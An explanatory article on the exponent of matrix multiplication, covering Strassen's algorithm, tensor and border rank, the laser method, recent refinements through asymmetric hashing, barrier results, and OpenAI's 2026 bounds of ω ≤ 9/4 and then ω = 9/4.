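# The 2.371177 bound on matrix multiplication and OpenAI's October 2026 bound of 9/4

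## The matrix multiplication exponent and who proved which bound

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), a team of ten from Google DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University and MIT, proved that ω < 2.371177 in August 2026 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. An OpenAI manuscript dated 2 October 2026 proved the stronger bound ω ≤ 9/4, or 2.25. A later OpenAI manuscript, dated 24 November 2026, proved that ω equals 9/4 exactly, so no algorithm can reach a lower exponent.

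### What the exponent measures

The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices X and Y by pairing each row of X with each column of Y. For each pair, it multiplies the matching entries and adds the results to get one entry of the product, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The product has n² entries, so the method uses n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions in total. For 2-by-2 matrices, that is 8 multiplications and 4 additions. Doubling n makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

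The exponent ω measures how much of that growth is unavoidable. Filmus (2017), in the lecture notes *Fast matrix multiplication*, counts each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers as one operation, whatever their size. The exponent ω is the infimum of all powers x for which some algorithm multiplies n-by-n matrices in at most a constant times n^x operations, meaning the largest number that no such x falls below. So for every positive ε, some algorithm needs at most a constant times n^(ω+ε) operations, though the constant may grow as ε shrinks.

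ω is defined as an infimum because the set of exponents that algorithms achieve may have no smallest member. According to Filmus, researchers at the time he wrote suspected that ω is 2 but that no algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices in at most a constant times n² operations.

This definition ignores constant factors, so a program with a lower exponent isn't necessarily faster on a real machine. According to Filmus, the first fast method, from 1969, is borderline practical, and most later ones are of purely theoretical interest. The exponent also matters beyond matrix multiplication, because inverting a matrix and solving a system of linear equations have the same exponent.

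### Strassen's seven multiplications

Volker Strassen set out to prove that the n³ method was optimal and ended up beating it. His scheme of 1969 multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Write x₁₁, x₁₂, x₂₁, x₂₂ for the entries of the left matrix and y₁₁, y₁₂, y₂₁, y₂₂ for those of the right one, and compute

- m₁ = (x₁₁ + x₂₂)(y₁₁ + y₂₂)
- m₂ = (x₂₁ + x₂₂) y₁₁
- m₃ = x₁₁ (y₁₂ − y₂₂)
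- m₄ = x₂₂ (y₂₁ − y₁₁)
- m₅ = (x₁₁ + x₁₂) y₂₂
- m₆ = (x₂₁ − x₁₁)(y₁₁ + y₁₂)
- m₇ = (x₁₂ − x₂₂)(y₂₁ + y₂₂)

The four entries of the product are then m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ (top left), m₃ + m₅ (top right), m₂ + m₄ (bottom left) and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ (bottom right). For example, m₃ + m₅ expands to x₁₁y₁₂ − x₁₁y₂₂ + x₁₁y₂₂ + x₁₂y₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving x₁₁y₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂, which is the top right entry given by the schoolbook method.

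On single numbers this looks like a poor trade. It saves one multiplication and raises the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. The gain appears when the entries are themselves matrices. Strassen's identities never swap an x with a y, and this matters, because the product of two matrices depends on their order. So one can cut an n-by-n matrix into four blocks of size n/2 and run the seven-product scheme on the blocks. Adding two blocks is cheap, at (n/2)² operations. Multiplying two blocks is the original problem at half the size, to which the same scheme applies again. If T(n) stands for the total cost, then

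T(n) = 7·T(n/2) + (a constant)·n².

Halving once leaves 7 products of size n/2, halving twice leaves 49 of size n/4, and k halvings leave 7^k of size n/2^k. The blocks are single numbers when 2^k = n, so k = log₂ n. The number of multiplications is then 7^(log₂ n), which equals n^(log₂ 7), and log₂ 7 is about 2.807. With eight products per step, the count would be 8^(log₂ n) = n³, which is no improvement. For n = 1,024, ten halvings reduce the count from 1,073,741,824 multiplications to 282,475,249.

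The extra additions don't change the exponent. After j halvings there are 7^j subproblems, and the additions in each take about (n/2^j)² operations, for a total of about n²·(7/4)^j at that depth. This total grows with j, so the deepest level dominates, and it too takes on the order of n^(log₂ 7) operations. If n is not a power of two, padding the matrices with zeros up to the next power at most doubles n, which changes only the constant factor.

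The same argument works for sizes other than 2. Any scheme that multiplies k-by-k matrices with r multiplications, and never swaps the order of factors, gives ω ≤ log r / log k. An identity for matrices of one fixed size therefore yields an algorithm for all sizes.

### Tensors and rank

Later work packs such schemes into a tensor, which here means a three-dimensional array of numbers. To get the tensor of 2-by-2 multiplication, attach a placeholder variable z to each entry of the answer and add everything up:

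x₁₁y₁₁z₁₁ + x₁₂y₂₁z₁₁ + x₁₁y₁₂z₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂z₁₂ + x₂₁y₁₁z₂₁ + x₂₂y₂₁z₂₁ + x₂₁y₁₂z₂₂ + x₂₂y₂₂z₂₂.

The coefficient of z₁₂ in this sum, x₁₁y₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂, is the entry in row 1, column 2 of the product. The array has three directions, or legs, one each for the x's, the y's and the z's. Each leg has length 4, so the array has 64 cells, of which eight hold a 1 and the rest hold a 0. This tensor is usually written ⟨2,2,2⟩, where ⟨n,m,p⟩ stands for multiplying an n-by-m matrix by an m-by-p matrix.

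A tensor has rank one if it is the product of a combination of x's, a combination of y's, and a combination of z's. It corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm. The algorithm adds up some x's, adds up some y's, multiplies the two sums, and uses the result in the outputs that appear in the z factor. For example, Strassen's m₅ becomes (x₁₁ + x₁₂) · y₂₂ · (z₁₂ − z₁₁), because the algorithm adds m₅ to the top right entry and subtracts it from the top left entry.

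The rank of a tensor is the least number of rank-one tensors that add up to it, and so the least number of such multiplications needed to compute it. The eight terms above show that ⟨2,2,2⟩ has rank at most 8. Strassen's scheme lowers this bound to 7, which is the exact rank. The inner product x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ of two lists of n numbers has rank n, so it can't be computed with fewer than n such multiplications.

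Filmus proves that counting only multiplications of this special form gives the same exponent as counting multiplications in arbitrary programs. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of terms with one x and one y each, so in any program without divisions one can discard all parts of intermediate results that have degree above two. (Programs with divisions take a little more work.) This leaves a list of products of linear combinations. Separating the x parts from the y parts at most doubles the length of the list, so a program with m multiplications becomes a rank-one scheme with at most 2m terms. The factor 2 doesn't affect the exponent, so ω is also the exponent at which the rank of ⟨n,n,n⟩ grows with n.

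For tensors, the counterpart of Strassen's recursion is the tensor product, which nests one computation inside another. Nesting ⟨2,2,2⟩ in itself gives ⟨4,4,4⟩, and the rank of a tensor product is at most the product of the ranks, so ⟨4,4,4⟩ has rank at most 7 × 7 = 49. Nesting also turns schemes for rectangular matrices into schemes for square ones. The tensors ⟨n,m,p⟩, ⟨m,p,n⟩ and ⟨p,n,m⟩ have the same rank because they differ only in the order of their legs, and nesting all three gives a square product of side nmp. If r multiplications are enough for ⟨n,m,p⟩, then r³ are enough for that square product, so (nmp)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

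### Approximate schemes and border rank

For ordinary matrices, a limit of matrices of rank r has rank at most r. For tensors this fails, and the failure turned out to be useful. Take two polynomials x₁ + x₂t and y₁ + y₂t, multiply them, and keep only the constant term x₁y₁ and the coefficient of t, which is x₁y₂ + x₂y₁. The tensor of this task is

T = x₁y₁z₂ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₂y₁z₁,

and its rank is 3. Yet two multiplications come as close to the answer as one likes. Compute x₁y₁, which is needed anyway, and (x₁ + εx₂)(y₁ + εy₂) for some small number ε. Subtract, and divide by ε. The result is x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + εx₂y₂, which is the right answer plus an error that vanishes with ε. With the polynomials 3 + 5t and 2 + 7t and ε = 0.001, the products are 6 and 6.031035, and the procedure returns 31.035 where the true coefficient is 31.

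The border rank of a tensor is the least number of multiplications that suffices in this approximate sense, so T has rank 3 and border rank 2. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, define border rank through reductions between tensors. A tensor S is a restriction of a tensor R if three linear maps, one for each leg, turn R into S exactly. Anyone who can compute R can then compute S without further multiplications, by taking linear combinations of the inputs beforehand and of the outputs afterwards. S is a degeneration of R if three such maps, which may now depend on a variable ε, turn R into ε^q S plus terms with higher powers of ε, for some whole number q. In the example above, T is a degeneration of two independent multiplications, with q = 1. The border rank of a tensor is the least r for which the tensor is a degeneration of r independent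 multiplications.

Border rank bounds ω just as rank does, because an approximate scheme can be made exact with negligible overhead per level when it is nested deeply. Suppose r multiplications produce ε^d times the target plus terms in higher powers of ε. Nesting the scheme t times uses r^t multiplications and produces ε^(td) times the nested target, again plus higher powers. To remove the error, we expand every factor in powers of ε and keep only the products whose powers add up to exactly td. These products sum to the nested target exactly, and there are at most (td + 2)(td + 1)/2 · r^t of them. The extra factor grows only like t², while r^t grows exponentially, so its t-th root tends to 1 and it does not affect the bound on ω.

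In 1979, Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti showed that the border rank of ⟨3,2,2⟩ is at most 10, whereas the schoolbook method uses 12 multiplications. This gives 12^(ω/3) ≤ 10, so ω < 2.7799, slightly below Strassen's bound.

### Several products at once

The direct sum of two tensors combines two computations that share nothing. Its array consists of two boxes that meet corner to corner, with zeros everywhere else. For example, multiplying x₁ by y₁ and, separately, x₂ by y₂ is the direct sum of two single multiplications. If both multiplications use the same x, as in x·y₁ and x·y₂, they share a leg and form a partial direct sum. The proof of 9/4 uses partial direct sums heavily.

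One can always do two independent computations one after the other, so the rank of a direct sum is at most the sum of the ranks. Arnold Schönhage found that the border rank can be far smaller than this sum. His example combines ⟨4,1,4⟩, a column of four numbers times a row of four, with ⟨1,9,1⟩, an inner product of length nine. Separately they need 16 and 9 multiplications, 25 in all, but their direct sum has border rank at most 17, only one more than the 16 needed for the first product alone.

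To turn such a bargain into a bound on ω, Schönhage proved the asymptotic sum inequality, published in 1981. If a direct sum of matrix products ⟨n₁,m₁,p₁⟩, ⟨n₂,m₂,p₂⟩ and so on has border rank at most r, then

(n₁m₁p₁)^(ω/3) + (n₂m₂p₂)^(ω/3) + … ≤ r.

For square products of sides n₁, n₂, …, the inequality is n₁^ω + n₂^ω + … ≤ r. In the example, it becomes 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17. The left side is 25 at ω = 3 and falls to 17 when ω is about 2.55, so ω can be at most about 2.55. This improvement comes entirely from computing the two products together, since each product alone gives only ω ≤ 3, as in 16^(ω/3) ≤ 16.

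Saving multiplications on many independent products also helps with a single product, because one large product is made of many small independent ones. Suppose a routine computes ℓ independent products of n-by-n matrices using r multiplications in total. Two matrices of side nN can each be cut into an N-by-N grid of n-by-n blocks. A good scheme for N-by-N matrices then multiplies them using R block multiplications, where R is about N^ω and none of which depends on the result of another. The routine can therefore do them in batches of ℓ, using r multiplications per batch and about (R/ℓ)·r overall. Since the large product needs at least about (nN)^ω multiplications, dividing both sides by N^ω gives n^ω ≤ r/ℓ. This is the same bound we would get if the routine computed one product with r/ℓ multiplications.

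Products of unequal shape, like Schönhage's two, need one more step. Nesting the direct sum of the two products, A and B, N times gives 2^N independent products in only N + 1 shapes, because a shape depends only on how often A occurs. At least one shape accounts for 1/(N + 1) or more of the total on the left side of the inequality. The products of that shape are identical in size, so the batching argument applies to them. After taking the Nth root, the loss of a factor N + 1 becomes negligible as N grows.

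Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd later showed that no single use of the inequality can give the best possible bound, because adding a suitable inner product to any identity that gives a bound on ω produces a better one. Strassen's laser method avoids this limit by starting with one tensor of low border rank whose parts overlap and extracting independent matrix products from larger and larger powers of it. Every record from 1986 until OpenAI's results of 2026 relies on this method.

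### What was proved, and when

All the results so far are upper bounds. Each one gives an algorithm, or proves that one exists, and so shows that ω is no larger than some number. For decades, the only known lower bound was that ω is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries and an algorithm needs at least n² steps to write them down (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Ran Raz proved a stronger lower bound of n² log n operations under mild restrictions, but a logarithm grows more slowly than any power of n, so the lower bound on ω is still 2.

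An upper bound alone cannot settle the value of ω, because a better algorithm may still be undiscovered. A long pause in the record is not evidence that the bound is close to the true value. Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 bound, for example, stood for twenty years before it was improved. When OpenAI proved ω ≤ 9/4 in October 2026, the true value could still lie anywhere from 2 to 2.25, and it had long been conjectured to be 2. Ruling out 2 requires a lower bound, which is a proof about all possible algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's 111-page manuscript of 24 November, which presents a lower bound that matches the October upper bound.

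The matrix entries belong to a field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the rational numbers, the complex numbers or the integers modulo a prime. The exponent could differ from field to field, so Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, write the field as a subscript on ω. Strassen's scheme works over every field, as do the algorithms with which Alman and Vassilevska Williams brought the record to 2.3728596. Amanov and colleagues state the later bound of 2.371339 for an arbitrary field. Dupont and colleagues base their bound of 2.371177 on the same theorem, so it also holds over every field.

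Most of the older values below come from Zadeh's *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), which also gives two small improvements on 2.371177. One is Zadeh's own, and the other is a public computational certificate under the name BSD, which is a set of exact numbers that anyone can check, not a paper. OpenAI's bound of 2.258 comes from *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), which lists it as a companion result that preceded 9/4.

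| Date | Authors | Result | Field of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | ω ≤ log₂ 7 < 2.807355 | every field |
| 1979 | Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti | ω < 2.7799 | rational, real and complex numbers |
| 1981 | Schönhage | ω < 2.522 | rational, real and complex numbers |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | ω < 2.375477 | every field |
| 2010 | Stothers | ω < 2.37369 | every field |
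| 2014 | Le Gall | ω < 2.3728639 | every field |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | ω < 2.3728596 | every field |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | ω < 2.371866 | every field |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | ω ≤ 2.371552 | every field |
| 2025 | Alman, Duan, Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | ω < 2.371339 | every field |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | ω < 2.371177 | every field |
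| 2026 | BSD (public certificate) | ω < 2.371169353 | rational, real and complex numbers |
| 6 October 2026 | Zadeh | ω < 2.37115924 | rational, real and complex numbers |
| 2026 | OpenAI (companion bound) | ω < 2.258 | complex numbers |
| 2 October 2026 | OpenAI | ω ≤ 9/4 = 2.25 | complex numbers |
| **24 November 2026** | **OpenAI** | **ω = 9/4 (equality)** | **every field** |

The rows run from the weakest bound to the strongest, so Zadeh's paper appears above an OpenAI manuscript dated four days earlier. Years up to 2025 are those of formal publication, but some results circulated earlier. The bound of Duan, Wu and Zhou appeared in 2022, and the bound of 2.371339 in 2024. A narrow entry in the last column reflects what the sources state and doesn't imply that the method fails over other fields. OpenAI's October proof was for the complex numbers, but Amanov and colleagues extended it to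 every field within the month, and Doğan and colleagues did so again in November by a different method. Since 9/4 is lower than all the bounds above it, those bounds now hold over every field too. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) says the November equality also holds over every field.

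## The laser method and the three bounds of 2022 to 2024

The three bounds proved between 2022 and 2024 all come from applying the laser method to the tensor that Coppersmith and Winograd used in 1990. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes the central step, which sets variables to zero in a large power of the tensor until only a direct sum of matrix products remains. Schönhage's inequality can then be applied to that sum. Nearly all progress since 1990 has come from reducing the loss in the zeroing step.

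### The Coppersmith–Winograd tensor

For a whole number q, the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor CW_q has q + 2 variables on each leg. On the first leg they are x₀, then x₁ to x_q, and one more, x′. The other two legs follow the same pattern. With i running from 1 to q, the tensor is

CW_q = Σᵢ (x₀yᵢzᵢ + xᵢy₀zᵢ + xᵢyᵢz₀) + x₀y₀z′ + x₀y′z₀ + x′y₀z₀.

It has 3q + 3 terms, but its border rank is at most q + 2. To see this, take the following combination of products:

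- ε⁻² Σᵢ (x₀ + εxᵢ)(y₀ + εyᵢ)(z₀ + εzᵢ)
- − ε⁻³ (x₀ + ε²Σxᵢ)(y₀ + ε²Σyᵢ)(z₀ + ε²Σzᵢ)
- + (ε⁻³ − qε⁻²)(x₀ + ε³x′)(y₀ + ε³y′)(z₀ + ε³z′)

The first line uses q products, and the other two use one each. When we expand them, all the terms that would grow without bound as ε shrinks cancel. For example, x₀y₀zᵢ has coefficient 1/ε in the first line and −1/ε in the second. What remains is CW_q plus an error that goes to zero with ε. For q = 6, eight multiplications therefore approximate all 21 terms of CW_q.

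The asymptotic rank of a tensor is the limit, as N grows, of the N-th root of the rank of its N-th power. For CW_q it is q + 2. It cannot be lower, because each leg has q + 2 variables and none is redundant.

The tensor also falls apart into small matrix products. Put the variables of each leg into three blocks: block 0 holds x₀, block 1 holds x₁ to x_q, and block 2 holds x′. Write Tᵢⱼₖ for the part of the tensor that uses x-block i, y-block j and z-block k. It is nonzero only when i + j + k = 2, which leaves six pieces:

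- T₀₁₁, T₁₀₁ and T₁₁₀ are the matrix products ⟨1,1,q⟩, ⟨q,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,q,1⟩.
- T₀₀₂, T₀₂₀ and T₂₀₀ are single multiplications, ⟨1,1,1⟩.

These six pieces overlap heavily, so the sum inequality, which requires independent pieces, can't be applied to them directly. If they were independent, it would give 3·q^(ω/3) + 3 ≤ q + 2. For q = 6 that means ω ≤ 0.86, which is impossible because ω is at least 2. The laser method is a way to account for the overlap.

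### Making the pieces independent

In the N-th power of CW_q, a block on each leg is a sequence of N digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A piece of the power consists of an x-sequence I, a y-sequence J and a z-sequence K whose digits add up to 2 in every position. Each piece is a tensor product of small matrix products, so it is also a matrix product.

Two pieces are independent if they share no block and if the blocks we keep for them don't combine into any third piece. The square of the tensor contains an example. Suppose we keep the x-blocks 02 and 20, the y-blocks 10 and 01, and the z-blocks 10 and 01, and set every other variable to zero. The digits add up to 22 in only two ways, 02 + 10 + 10 and 20 + 01 + 01, so two independent products remain.

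For large N, Coppersmith and Winograd found a systematic way to choose the blocks. Pick a prime M and random numbers b and w₁ to w_N modulo M, and give every block a hash value:

- h(I) = 2Σ wₜIₜ for an x-block
- h(J) = 2b + 2Σ wₜJₜ for a y-block
- h(K) = b + Σ wₜ(2 − Kₜ) for a z-block

In any nonzero piece, Iₜ + Jₜ = 2 − Kₜ, so h(I) + h(J) = 2h(K) modulo M. The three hash values are in arithmetic progression, with the z-value in the middle. The method keeps only the blocks whose hash values lie in a set without three distinct numbers in arithmetic progression, such as {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14} when M is large enough. A piece can therefore survive only if its three hash values are equal.

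This sorts the surviving blocks into buckets that don't interact. Choosing M close to the number of wanted pieces per block leaves about one wanted piece for each block in its bucket, and removing the remaining clashes loses only a constant factor. Salem and Spencer showed that progression-free sets can be almost as large as M, so the whole procedure loses only a subexponential factor in N, which doesn't affect ω.

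### The first power, with numbers

The remaining choice is which pieces to keep. Let α be the fraction of positions in which a piece uses one of the three larger products. These positions are split equally among the three larger products, and the other positions are split equally among the three single multiplications. Each x-sequence then contains the digits 0, 1 and 2 with frequencies (2 − α)/3, 2α/3 and (1 − α)/3, and the same holds for the other legs.

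The number of sequences with these frequencies is about 2^(HN), where H is the entropy of the three frequencies. (The entropy of p₁, p₂, p₃ is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.) Each surviving product needs its own x-block, so there can be at most about 2^(HN) of them, and hashing achieves nearly that many. Each one is a square matrix product of side q^(αN/3). The sum inequality then becomes

H + (ω/3)·α·log₂ q ≤ log₂(q + 2).

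With q = 6, α = 0.952 and N = 3,000, each piece uses each of the larger products 952 times and each single multiplication 48 times. The entropy is about 1.0418, so about 2^3125 independent products remain. Computing the whole power takes about 8^3000 = 2^9000 multiplications, or about 2^5875 per product. Each product is of matrices with side 6^952, about 2^2461. The ratio of the last two exponents, before rounding to whole numbers, is 5874.6/2460.9, so ω is at most about 2.3872.

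The number of rows in a matrix of side 6^952 has 741 digits, which helps explain why nobody runs these algorithms. The few single multiplications still affect the bound. With α = 1, the same formula gives only 2.416 for q = 6 and 2.404 for q = 8.

### Why higher powers gained less and less

Coppersmith and Winograd lowered their bound from 2.3872 to 2.3755 by using the square of CW_q as the starting tensor. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication: Limitations of the Laser Method* (2014), Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained why this helps even though the first analysis already takes large powers. Some overlapping pieces in the square merge into a larger matrix product, so the analysis doesn't have to discard all but one of them.

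Each block of the square is labeled with the sum of its two digits, a number from 0 to 4. The 36 pieces of the square then combine into 15, one for each triple of these numbers adding up to 4. For example, T₀₁₃ consists of two overlapping copies of ⟨1,1,q⟩ that together form the single product ⟨1,1,2q⟩, and T₀₂₂ is ⟨1,1,q² + 2⟩. Only T₁₁₂, T₁₂₁ and T₂₁₁ are not matrix products, and Coppersmith and Winograd broke those up by applying the laser method to them separately.

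The same recursion works for the fourth power, the eighth and so on. The cube brings no improvement, and the calculations for the fourth power were so laborious that further progress required computers. For q = 5, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall give the following values.

| Power of CW₅ | Bound from the recursive laser method | Floor for this and all further doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3935 | 2.3078 |
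| 2 | 2.3756 | 2.3349 |
| 4 | 2.3730 | 2.3659 |
| 8 | 2.3729 | 2.3723 |
| 16 | 2.3729 | 2.3725 |

The middle column falls and the last one rises, which leaves less room for improvement. Each analysis reuses the values that the previous one found for the smaller pieces, so it inherits the previous one's losses. Complete mergers also become rarer. They occur when one of a piece's three numbers is zero, as in 12 of the 15 pieces of the square, 24 of the 45 pieces of the fourth power and 48 of the 153 pieces of the eighth. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall concluded from the floor for the sixteenth power that no analysis of this kind could give a bound below 2.3725 at any power. Le Gall's record from the thirty-second power was 2.3728639, so such an analysis could lower it by less than 0.0004.

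The last record before 2022 came from reducing a different loss. In high powers, the frequencies of the numbers on each leg no longer determine which pieces occur, so zeroing out whole blocks leaves some number m of unwanted pieces for each wanted one. Earlier work removed the unwanted pieces greedily and kept about 1/m of the wanted ones. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) instead keeps each wanted piece at random with probability p and sets to zero every variable that no kept piece uses. An unwanted piece takes its three blocks from three different wanted pieces, so it survives only with probability p³. For m = 300 and p = 1/30, 1/30 of the wanted pieces survive, and removing the remaining unwanted pieces loses at most 1/90 of the original wanted pieces. That leaves at least 1/45 of them, compared with about 1/300 under the greedy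 method.

In general, the surviving share is of order 1/√m. Yet the record fell by only about four millionths. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*, Vassilevska Williams recalled asking Strassen whether he thought an exponent of 2 was possible. He said no, and the November 2026 proof confirms his answer.

### Combination loss

Duan, Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing*, found a loss between two levels of the recursion, where earlier authors had not looked. The loss already occurs in the square of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

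A z-block of a large power of the square is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 4, each the sum of two digits. A 2 can arise as 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, and the best frequency of each split depends on the piece the 2 belongs to. For 0 + 2 and 2 + 0, the best frequency is 1/(2 + q²) each in T₀₂₂ and T₂₀₂, and 1/(2 + q^ω) each in T₁₁₂. For q = 6 and ω near 2.375, about 94.7 percent of the 2s in T₀₂₂ should split as 1 + 1, compared with 97.2 percent in T₁₁₂.

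In the old procedure, hashing assigned each z-block to one product, which fixed the positions where the block's 2s belonged to T₁₁₂ and those where they belonged to T₀₂₂ or T₂₀₂. The next step kept only the finer blocks inside it that split at the right rate in each set of positions. Many other finer blocks had the same overall rate but distributed the splits differently between the positions. The procedure set these to zero, even though they differed from the kept ones only by a rearrangement and so should have been just as useful. The combination loss is the ratio of the number of finer blocks with the right overall rate to the number kept.

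The loss is exponential because entropy is concave, which means that mixing two different rates gives more arrangements than keeping them apart. If the 2s were split evenly between the two kinds of piece, the rates above would give a loss of about 0.003 bits per position, or a factor of about eight for every thousand positions. A loss this small affects the bound on ω only in the third or fourth decimal place.

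### Asymmetric hashing

To recover the loss, Duan and colleagues use the same z-block for many products, each with its T₁₁₂ positions in different places. A finer block that splits at the right rates for one product will almost certainly split only at the average rate in another product's T₁₁₂ positions, so the two products use almost entirely different variables within the z-block.

This requires enough x- and y-blocks, since each of them still belongs to only one product. In the older analyses, all three legs had equally many blocks. Duan and colleagues choose frequencies that give more x- and y-blocks than z-blocks, and larger z-blocks in return. They then match each z-block with exponentially many pairs of x- and y-blocks. This unequal treatment of the legs is called asymmetric hashing. Coppersmith and Winograd had used a similar device in 1990 for an asymmetric tensor, but it was surprising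 to try it on CW_q, which is symmetric in its three legs.

Two problems remain. The first is that variables meant for one product could combine with variables meant for another. At a position that belongs to T₂₀₂, the y-digits are both 0, so the x-digits must mirror the z-digits. If z splits as 0 + 2, for example, x must split as 2 + 0. Since each x-block belongs to one product, one can discard its finer blocks whose rates don't suit that product. A z-block meant for another product has the average rate at these positions, so it has nothing left to combine with. The x- and y-blocks have to stay unshared for this to work.

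Second, a few finer z-blocks fit two products at once. Duan and colleagues set those blocks to zero, which leaves holes, or missing entries, in the resulting matrix products. To repair a product, they shuffle the rows and columns of the input matrices at random, so that the holes fall in random places, and combine the answers from several broken copies. If each copy is missing half of its entries, the probability that a given entry is missing from all of ten copies is about one in a thousand.

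For the square, this lowered the bound from 2.375477 to 2.374631. The eighth power gave ω < 2.371866, which is below the limit of 2.3725 that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had proved for the method. The results are consistent because that limit assumed the old values for the pieces of the lower powers, which Duan and colleagues improved.

### From 2.371866 to 2.371339

The next two papers let products share more, and they discard less. The blocks of a single CW_q are level 1, those of its square are level 2, those of its fourth power are level 3, and so on. Duan and colleagues allow products to share a z-block at the top level if they use different blocks one level down.

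Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication*, require the products to differ only at level 1. In the fourth power, each number in a top-level block is a sum of four digits. They therefore prescribe how often each of the 81 possible strings of four digits occurs, which they call a complete split distribution, whereas Duan and colleagues prescribed only how a number splits into two. This allows more products to share a block, and the fourth power gave ω ≤ 2.371552, a better bound than the eighth power had given before.

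The finer prescriptions carry over from one step of the recursion to the next, and different steps may impose them on different legs. Holes therefore appear on all three legs, and the shuffling method can't repair them. Vassilevska Williams and colleagues first make the holes rare by allowing a small tolerance in the prescribed frequencies. They then take one broken copy of the target tensor and divide each leg's variables into those present in the copy and those missing from it, which splits the target into eight parts. The broken copy supplies the part that involves no missing variables. Each of the other seven involves a small set of missing variables on at least one leg, so it is a much smaller tensor, and they build it by the same procedure from further broken copies.

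The 2020 refinement conflicts with this idea because it relies on removing all three blocks of an unwanted product. When other products use the same z-block, one can remove only the x- and y-blocks. An unwanted piece then survives with probability p² instead of p³, which is no better than the method before 2020.

Alman and colleagues also shared the y-blocks, leaving only the x-blocks unshared, and gave each leg its own procedure for setting variables to zero. The x-block of a product limits which level-1 y-blocks the product can use, and this is enough to assign every level-1 y-block to one product. The two legs together then determine the level-1 z-blocks. For the y-leg, this also removes the penalty for unwanted pieces, which the 2020 refinement had only reduced. The fourth power gave ω < 2.371339. On the second power, where the numbers are easier to compare, the bound fell from 2.374399,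 their figure for the method of Duan and colleagues, to 2.37432.

| Paper | Bound | Power | Legs with shared blocks | Products sharing a block must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 2.371866 | eighth | z | one level down |
| Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | fourth | z | at level 1 |
| Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | fourth | y and z | at level 1 |

The natural final step would be to share the blocks of all three legs. Alman and colleagues see no way to do this, because their control over the y- and z-blocks depends on each x-block belonging to a single product. They believe they have reached the limit of generalizing the 2022 idea.

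Computation was the other bottleneck. Each of these bounds comes from solving a large optimization problem over the frequencies, and giving up the symmetry between the legs adds variables. Their solver could take many days for a single matrix shape. The theorem could still give a better bound, and Dupont and colleagues later reached 2.371177 by applying it at recursion level four, the eighth power.

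The gains for rectangular matrices were more noticeable. The product of an n-by-n^κ matrix and an n^κ-by-n matrix has n² entries, so the exponent for computing it cannot be below 2. Vassilevska Williams and colleagues proved that the exponent is exactly 2 for κ up to 0.321334, up from the previous limit of 0.31389. Bounds by Alman and colleagues for other shapes reduced the time for finding shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in an unweighted directed graph with n vertices to about n^2.5275.

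### How far the approach could go

The floor of 2.3078 in the first row of the table for CW₅ still applies to all three papers. To prove it, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall considered a stronger laser method than anyone had used. After the zeroing-out, one may merge any group of surviving pieces whose sum is a matrix product. They proved that merging can add at most

((ω − 2)/3) · H((1 − α)/2, α, (1 − α)/2)

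to the left side of the first-power inequality. For q = 5 the two sides then balance just above 2.3078, so this method can't give a better bound from any power of CW₅. They suspected that even this was too generous and that the true limit is higher.

The floor rises from 2.2387 at q = 1 to 2.3508 at q = 8, the largest value listed. ω is now known to be 9/4, so the method could never have reached the true exponent for any listed q except 1. For q = 1 the floor is slightly below 9/4, but the recursive laser method gets only to 2.6312 by the sixteenth power.

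In 2018, Alman and Vassilevska Williams extended the barriers far beyond the laser method by studying how many independent multiplications can be extracted from the starting tensor. Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam (2018), in *Barriers for fast matrix multiplication from irreversibility*, expressed this idea as a single quantity that applies to every starting tensor.

The subrank of a tensor is the largest number of independent multiplications that are a restriction of it. The asymptotic subrank is the corresponding number per factor in large powers, just as the asymptotic rank is the cost per factor. The irreversibility of a tensor t is the ratio

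i(t) = log(asymptotic rank of t) / log(asymptotic subrank of t).

It measures the loss from building t out of independent multiplications and then turning t back into independent multiplications. It is never below 1 and equals 1 when nothing is lost.

Christandl and colleagues prove that no bound on ω obtained through a fixed tensor t can be lower than 2·i(t). Suppose a power of t can be computed with r multiplications and yields the product of two n-by-n matrices, which gives the bound log r / log n. Strassen had shown that a large n-by-n product can in turn yield about n² independent multiplications. Going through t therefore converts r multiplications into about n², so log r / log n² is at least i(t). Doubling both sides gives the theorem.

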